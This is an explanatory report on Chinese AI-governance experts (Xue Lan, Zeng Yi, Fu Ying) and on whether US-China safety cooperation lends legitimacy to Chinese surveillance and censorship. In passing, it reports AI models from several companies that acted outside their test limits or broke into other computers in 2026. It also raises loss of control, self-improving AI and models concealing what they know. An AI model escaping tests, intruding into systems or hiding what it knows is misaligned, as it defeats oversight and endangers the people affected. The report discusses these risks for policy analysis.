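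Xue described a gentler approach on 29 April 2026, when he and Zeng joined a panel in Washington by video. Senator Bernie Sanders had convened it to discuss existential risk. Xue said that governments and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse", and he counted Chinese companies' voluntary commitments as part of China's system for regulating AI. In Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he advises regulators to avoid heavy punishment "when nudge may work", except for clear dangers to the public interest. This advice is consistent with the *Science* article only if the exception covers the most dangerous AI systems, and Xue did not say whether it does.

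Xue was more direct about the danger in a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, translated by Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs. He called loss of control the most concerning kind of risk and said it had already begun to emerge. He described AI that improves itself with no engineers involved as "a stage that must be avoided". He also mentioned that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for a pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue explained the danger of self-improvement but did not answer the question.

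In Washington he rejected the idea of an AI race between the United States and China, partly because a disruptive invention elsewhere could change who leads. He wanted American and Chinese researchers to develop safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols together, and to help poorer countries use AI.

### Safety as a global public good

Xue was the lead drafter of a July 2024 report in which several Chinese institutions described AI safety as a global public good. In economics, a public good such as street lighting is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from benefiting).

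Countries tend to spend too little on such goods. Suppose that a method for detecting deception in AI models would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $4 million to each of five countries. The method is worth developing, because the five would gain $20 million in total. But a country that paid for it alone would lose $6 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. If the five split the cost, each would pay $2 million and come out $2 million ahead. Once the method exists, a sixth country can use it at almost no extra cost, so keeping it secret wastes most of its value. This is a reason to fund such methods jointly and share them widely.

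Xue gave another reason in Washington, saying, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." If an escaped model or an engineered disease could cross borders, everyone's protection would depend partly on the least careful developer. A country would then benefit from sharing safety methods even with a rival.

Sharing safety knowledge is difficult because some of it is also dangerous. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may reveal something about how to make one, and a technique for controlling a model may make it more useful to an army. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), a paper whose many co-authors include scholars at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, identifies this tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of risky capabilities. Governments would therefore have to decide method by method what to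 share.

Xue's case for sharing safety knowledge is narrower than some Chinese official language. China's 2025 action plan calls AI itself an "international public good", but a chip in one data centre is not available to another, and a company can refuse customers access to its model. A government can accept Xue's case and still restrict chip exports.

### Zeng Yi

Zeng directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, sits on China's national AI governance committee, and has served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, one sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

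Zeng also briefed the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, telling it that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Singer and colleagues mistakenly date the meeting to 18 October. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, cites the Chinese ambassador's speech of 18 July and the text of Zeng's remarks, published the next day.

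On the Sanders panel, Zeng said that there was still no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe, and that he and Xue had both supported a statement calling for a halt to it. He gave present systems as much attention. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he thinks people could cause a catastrophe simply by misunderstanding today's AI, which processes information without understanding it, and letting it make decisions. His institute has identified 94 classes of AI safety threat, and Zeng said they all have counterparts in human society because the models learn from human data.

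Zeng Yi also argued that perfectly safe AI may be impossible, citing the work of the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Their theorems show that no general procedure can settle every mathematical question or predict the behaviour of every program. But they do not rule out proving that a particular program has a particular property, so they support a weaker conclusion than Zeng suggested. His practical advice, to make AI as safe as possible before increasing its power, does not depend on the theorems.

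Zeng's remedy is partly moral. He hopes that people will set AI a better example by treating other animals better, and that a future superintelligence could be "super altruistic". He also wants AI kept away from nuclear weapons. Governments could agree to that, but it is hard to see how a treaty could make a society kinder. He told Sanders that scientists should stay independent and that consensus was no longer enough without concrete, technically feasible measures.

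### Fu Ying and the dispute over open models

Fu, who was also China's ambassador to Britain, founded Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Her argument is more political than those of Yao and Zeng. At a forum in Paris on 10 February 2025, she described two levels of risk, one from the use of AI and one from its development, and called geopolitical interference a third. If countries use advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She blamed the poor atmosphere on American efforts to block China's technological progress and mentioned no Chinese contribution to it.

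Fu and Bengio, who was on the same panel, disagreed about open-source models. *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an account by her own centre, Tsinghua CISS, summarizes both sides. Fu said that open source has risks but helps people find and fix safety flaws quickly, and that it suits the Chinese belief in developing AI to benefit the people. She was more worried by the "complete opacity" of some large companies' models. Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse open models, though he accepted that openness makes problems easier to find.

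Fu has a point about opacity, since outsiders cannot check a model that a company keeps entirely closed. But finding a flaw in an open model does not remove it from the copies people already have. Users of ordinary open-source software protect themselves by installing the repaired version, whereas the person holding a flawed AI model may be an attacker, who has no reason to replace it. A company can also let independent testers examine a closed model without releasing it to everyone.

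Yao and Bengio addressed this problem in the London statement. Its signatories say that open releases are irreversible and that the safeguards on such models are "fragile and routinely bypassed". They recommend testing, delays where necessary and removing dangerous biological knowledge from training data, but do not propose a ban. Fu had accepted some limits in 2024, when she signed the Beijing statement on stopping the distribution of dangerous models. Her remarks in Paris are therefore better read as a general preference for openness than as a claim that companies should release every model.

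Two researchers at Fu's centre spoke for themselves in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), which is the closest thing to an update from Fu's side that year. Sun Chenghao wanted China and the United States to name the departments responsible for AI risks and agree which incidents they must report to each other. Zhou Bo praised China's emphasis on open-source technology.

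### The United Nations or a network of institutes

Xue gives the UN the largest role. In the People's Daily interview, he said its 193 members give it legitimacy and that WAICO would complement it by turning ideas into action. In Paris, Fu defended a network of Chinese institutions, saying it lets many organizations share knowledge and talk to foreign counterparts. Yao has mostly worked through meetings of scientists, while Zeng has worked through both the UN and his Beijing institute.

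These preferences can coexist, but they suit different risks. At the Paris side event where Yao spoke, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that preventing a loss of control depends mainly on the few countries with the most advanced technology. Xue's view of the industry supports this. He told People's Daily that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build the largest models. An agreement between those two would cover most of the developers concerned, and they could reach it without waiting for the other 191 UN members. Preventing misuse would require many more governments to cooperate, because attackers can use a downloaded model anywhere.

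### How freely can they speak?

Singer and colleagues explain that academics in China often bring policy ideas to the leadership, but university presidents are generally Party officials and research priorities stay in line with national goals. Within those limits, the four have had some room to express their own views. Yao gave his warning about elimination at a major conference in Shanghai and has remained prominent since. Zeng and Xue went further than official policy when they supported a halt to superintelligence. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment describe official pushback against calls for an AI slowdown, and say Chinese technology and policy experts are sceptical of such calls but don't reject them outright.

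Criticism of Chinese institutions is harder to find. Xue told Sanders that China's regulatory system "still has weaknesses and problems", but neither he nor Zeng criticized a Chinese company or ministry by name. Fox News called the two men "Chinese AI governance officials", which overstates their authority, because they advise the state but cannot make commitments for it.

The audience also matters. In Washington, Xue stressed what China and the United States could do together. Three months later, in People's Daily, he praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and said there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States for now. He expressed concern about losing control of AI in both places. That concern is better evidence of what he believes than his praise for Xi, because a scholar in his position might praise Xi in the Party's newspaper whatever he thought. Silence is just as hard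 to interpret, since a Chinese academic who says nothing about a government policy may support it or may have decided that objecting in public is too risky.

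## How do Chinese officials and experts answer the charge of legitimizing surveillance and censorship?

Chinese officials, state media and experts mostly answer Western objections to cooperation by talking about shared danger, equal treatment and American motives. The clearest replies came in disputes over Britain's 2023 AI summit and a 2026 essay by the American executive Dario Amodei. China Daily's editorial on the summit and the foreign ministry's replies about the essay do not mention surveillance or censorship. Readers therefore have to infer most of the Chinese answer to the legitimization charge from statements on other subjects.

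### The charge

At its strongest, the charge has three premises:

1. Democratic governments that work with China on AI safety give it standing as a responsible AI power.
2. The Chinese state can use this standing to defend surveillance and censorship at home, or to export them.
3. The resulting harm outweighs any safety gained.

Critics seldom spell out all three. Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, came close in October 2023, when she wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw China's invitation to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quotes her letter as saying that China had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions" and saw AI as "a means of state control". She also doubted that inviting China would improve safety, writing that "no reasonable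 person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, according to The Independent. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, was more concerned with appearances. He told the Daily Mail that engaging with China "only makes us look weak", HuffPost UK reported.

Standing might help a censor in a less obvious way. Anthropic, the American AI company that Amodei runs, argues that the countries and political systems that lead in AI can shape its rules and norms. If so, the Chinese government would only have to get censorship accepted as one of several normal ways to make AI safe, without persuading anyone that it is good. Other governments could then copy it without embarrassment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping its Chinese competitors behind, but the mechanism is still plausible.

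### Britain's invitation to China

Sunak first said that the summit would be open to "like-minded" countries. In September 2023 his foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that China was invited, arguing that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks while excluding a leading AI nation. Sunak stood by the invitation after Truss's letter, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying" to engage the leading AI powers, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). His spokesman told reporters, "We recognise that China is an authoritarian country," according to The Independent. The British government was in effect disputing the third premise, that the harm outweighs the safety gained, while criticizing the Chinese system to try to limit the standing it gave China.

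China Daily's complaint was almost the reverse of Truss's. *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial the state newspaper published before Cleverly's confirmation, objected that Britain might admit China only "in some capacity" while like-minded countries made the decisions. It called on Sunak to invite China as a full participant and stop trying to "politicize technological issues". Otherwise, it argued, the summit would be a tool for enforcing Washington's rules. The editorial appeared days after Duncan Smith had said that China was not part of the "free world", but it did not discuss how the Chinese state uses AI. It slightly supports the first premise, since China Daily wanted equal standing for China.

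China attended the AI summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration. Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the British think tank Institute for Government, that Sunak appeared to have survived the controversy.

In Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying cited China's attendance at the Bletchley summit and its signature of the declaration as evidence that it takes AI safety seriously, according to Tsinghua CISS. She did not use them to defend surveillance or censorship. Inside China, the summit seems to have helped people who worry about catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues conclude that Chinese participation in Bletchley and similar forums "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", though one that ranked below economic growth. Engagement did therefore confer legitimacy, including on Chinese scientists who share a cause with Western safety researchers.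 Truss's prediction that China would break its word is harder to check because the declaration contained few specific promises.

### Amodei's essay and the Chinese response

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under his proposal, companies would first admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would finally try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Global pacing would need cooperation with China, which he called "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", as quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and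 a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the output of another).

Amodei shares some of the critics' fears but does not accept their conclusion. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article critical of him, quotes him describing China as a country that "operates a high-tech surveillance state". But he treats this as a reason to keep China behind while negotiating with it, whereas Truss treated it as a reason to stay away.

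The foreign ministry responded on 14 September, after Reuters asked about the essay and its claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger US national security. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" will only hamper global AI governance, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). In context, "fear-mongering" probably means stories about a Chinese threat, though an English reader could think Guo was calling the dangers of AI exaggerated. The Chinese wording, in Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事).

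Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify, and the next day's reply supports this reading. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026), Guo called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" and pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

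Guo did not respond to the word "autocratic". That is weak evidence of evasion, because the reporters had asked about national security and biological weapons, and the ministry may well have discussed surveillance on other occasions.

Global Times, a state-run tabloid, was harsher. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true aim was to curb China's AI and exclude China from global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). A Global Times news report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), shortened Amodei's sentence so that he appeared to say China had "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". He had compared China only with other autocratic countries. The cut made the remark more flattering and removed its criticism of China as an autocracy.

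### Sovereignty, shared danger and motives

One Chinese position is that no government may judge another's political system. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) lists full respect for each country's policies and practices among the Initiative's core components. In Paris, Fu similarly advised countries to respect one another's "core interests and major concerns on divergent issues". Neither text mentions surveillance, but the principle would rule out foreign criticism of it.

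Under this principle, foreigners would simply leave the harm out of their calculations, which does not refute any of the three premises. If a government agreed to do so as a condition of cooperation, the charge would become more convincing, because the Chinese state would have gained protection from criticism. The principle is also hard to reconcile with the human-rights language in the UN resolution that China drafted in 2024.

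A much better argument is that AI's risks are "inherently shared by all humanity", as Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) puts it, and that no single country can resolve them. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, made the same case on 23 October when he called for China and the United States to discuss globally applicable rules that would "safeguard common security", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

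An epidemic started with the help of an AI system would do just as much harm if the system came from a democracy. Recent accidents have also involved both American and Chinese models. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, by Dylan Welch, lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot that acted outside the limits of their tests in 2026. The argument that the danger is shared answers the claim that the harm of cooperation outweighs the safety gained, provided that cooperation actually makes people safer. Truss's doubts about Chinese compliance are doubts about this condition. Repeating that the danger is shared does not remove them, but a way to check compliance would. Amodei's plan mentions that verification is difficult, and Chinese experts close to CnAISDA have discussed technical methods for it.

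Chinese commentators also say that the critics really want to contain China. Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese open-source models. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), several experts say that Americans for and against a slowdown both want to hold China back. Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times, writes in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026) that Amodei does want to reduce the danger from AI, but also wants the slowdown to be a cage for Chinese AI.

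Amodei's own writing supports part of this, since he said openly that his measures could widen America's lead over the next three to five years. But a critic with a selfish motive may still be right about surveillance, and commercial rivalry does not explain why Truss and Duncan Smith, who are politicians, object. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, calls it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while restricting its access to chips. Doing both is awkward and gives China a reason to refuse, but it is possible, since Washington negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union while restricting exports to it.

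A related tactic is to accuse the critic of the same conduct. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University told Suo (2026), in *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”*, that the United States was a thief crying "stop thief" (贼喊捉贼). He was responding to a former Pentagon official's article on Chinese AI and cyberattacks, and he pointed to the American military's use of AI in the war with Iran. This is a fair reason to apply the same standard to both countries, but it doesn't change the facts about Chinese surveillance.

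Finally, Chinese officials could point to their own documents, such as the Initiative's clauses on privacy and non-discrimination, which Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) reported. A defender of cooperation could argue that the more prominent such a document becomes, the easier it is to hold China to it, so extra standing might restrain surveillance as well as excuse it. That would count against the second premise. But this argument is an inference, and Global Times used the clauses to draw a contrast with American chip controls. The clauses are also hard to enforce because the Initiative has no complaints procedure.

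### Can safety be kept apart from censorship?

The remaining reply is that countries can work on AI safety while setting aside their other disputes. Fu said in Paris that the governance of AI safety "should transcend geopolitical interference". *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, a 2020 paper co-written by Zeng Yi, makes a similar case. It argues that misunderstanding undermines trust between East Asia and the West more than people often suppose, and that governments can sometimes agree on practical measures while disagreeing about values. If this is right, a joint test of whether AI models help people make nerve agents need not imply any position on free speech.

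Hu thinks the subjects are hard to separate. In his article on Amodei, he wrote that AI is still embedded in geopolitics. He meant this as a warning about Washington, but a critic of Beijing could make the same point.

Chinese regulation partly supports the charge. Singer and colleagues trace that regulation through the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 rules on deepfakes, when officials' immediate priority seemed to be content security. The 2023 rules on generative AI followed the same pattern, and their assessments were largely political. The government softened those rules between the draft and the final version of July 2023, which put equal emphasis on development and *anquan*, but it did so to make room for economic growth and kept the political limits.

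The same Chinese institutions often test AI models for both political content and safety risks. According to Singer and colleagues, three CnAISDA members (CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI) have tested for problems ranging from output that harms China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality and nature of these tests are sometimes unclear. Other Chinese safety work is easier to separate from censorship. SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions developed by Chinese scientists, includes questions on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

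Combining safety questions and politically censored questions in one score can distort the result. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 800 asking for help with dangerous chemistry and 200 on forbidden political subjects, and a model gets a point for each refusal. A model that refuses every chemistry question and answers every political one scores 80 percent. Another that refuses 700 of the chemistry questions and all the political ones scores 90 percent, although it gives dangerous help 100 times. A foreign institute that accepted the combined score would reward censorship and pick the more dangerous model.

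Testers who can see the questions can easily solve this problem by scoring the chemistry questions separately and leaving out the political ones. Safety and censorship are therefore separable in principle, but in China someone has to separate them. Fu makes a general appeal without saying who would do this.

### Which kinds of cooperation could carry censorship?

The risk probably varies a lot with the type of cooperation. No Chinese official has published a plan for keeping political content out of joint safety work, so what follows is inference from how each type would work.

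An alert about an AI incident carries little risk if both governments agree on a narrow list of incidents. The accidents that Welch describes involved models breaking out of tests or into other computers, and reporting them requires no view about speech. Under a looser list, a Chinese official might count a chatbot that spreads political rumours as an *anquan* incident. If alerts included names or account details, a government might also call a dissident an attacker and ask for help finding them. The two sides could avoid most of these problems by exchanging technical details but no personal data.

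Research on loss of control is harder to limit to safety uses, because a method that reliably stops a model from doing what its developer forbids can also stop it from discussing censored subjects. But Chinese companies already censor their models without foreign help, so publishing such research probably does little extra harm. Some of it might even work against censors. For example, a tool that detects when a model conceals what it knows could help outsiders prove that a Chinese model is withholding an answer.

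Shared evaluations need the most care, especially when governments move from testing models together to accepting one another's certificates. Participants in CnAISDA's closed-door meeting in July 2026 discussed recognizing one another's safety standards. If a foreign regulator accepted a Chinese certificate without seeing the test questions, it might be endorsing a model partly for its political obedience. This is the clearest case in which safety cooperation could legitimize censorship.

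China is more likely to export surveillance or censorship through training, equipment and model sales to other governments than through a safety dialogue. It can offer these through WAICO or bilaterally, whether or not Western governments discuss loss of control with it, so refusing a dialogue would do little to stop them. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi needed only to create "political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. This smaller step would give Xi a little prestige but no new tool for surveillance or censorship.

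### Chinese critics at home and abroad

Censorship also limits what foreigners can learn from Chinese experts. On 13 September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote a blog post on whether advanced AI would lead to communism or to rule by a few technology companies. He broke off his description of communism because he was "worried this won't clear the censors otherwise" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply to everyone. His distrust may be sincere, since he volunteered it in a personal post in which he also complained about censors, so not every Chinese objection to Anthropic should be treated as a government talking point.

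Chinese people abroad can write more freely about the state, although for some, doing so could put relatives in China at risk. Xiao Qiang, a Chinese human-rights advocate at the University of California, Berkeley, described the combination of online censorship, facial recognition and mass data collection in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019). His account supports the view that the Chinese state uses AI for repression, but it does not show whether a safety dialogue makes the repression worse.

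An exile could reasonably support or oppose cooperation. Surveillance directly harms people in China, which is a reason to object to anything that makes it look normal. They would also be among the first victims of a dangerous Chinese model, and a boycott would not protect them. Someone who gave weight to both concerns might accept cooperation on conditions, for example that foreign governments keep raising surveillance in public and invite independent Chinese researchers as well as state-approved ones. Such conditions would be hard to reconcile with China's insistence on respect for each country's own practices.
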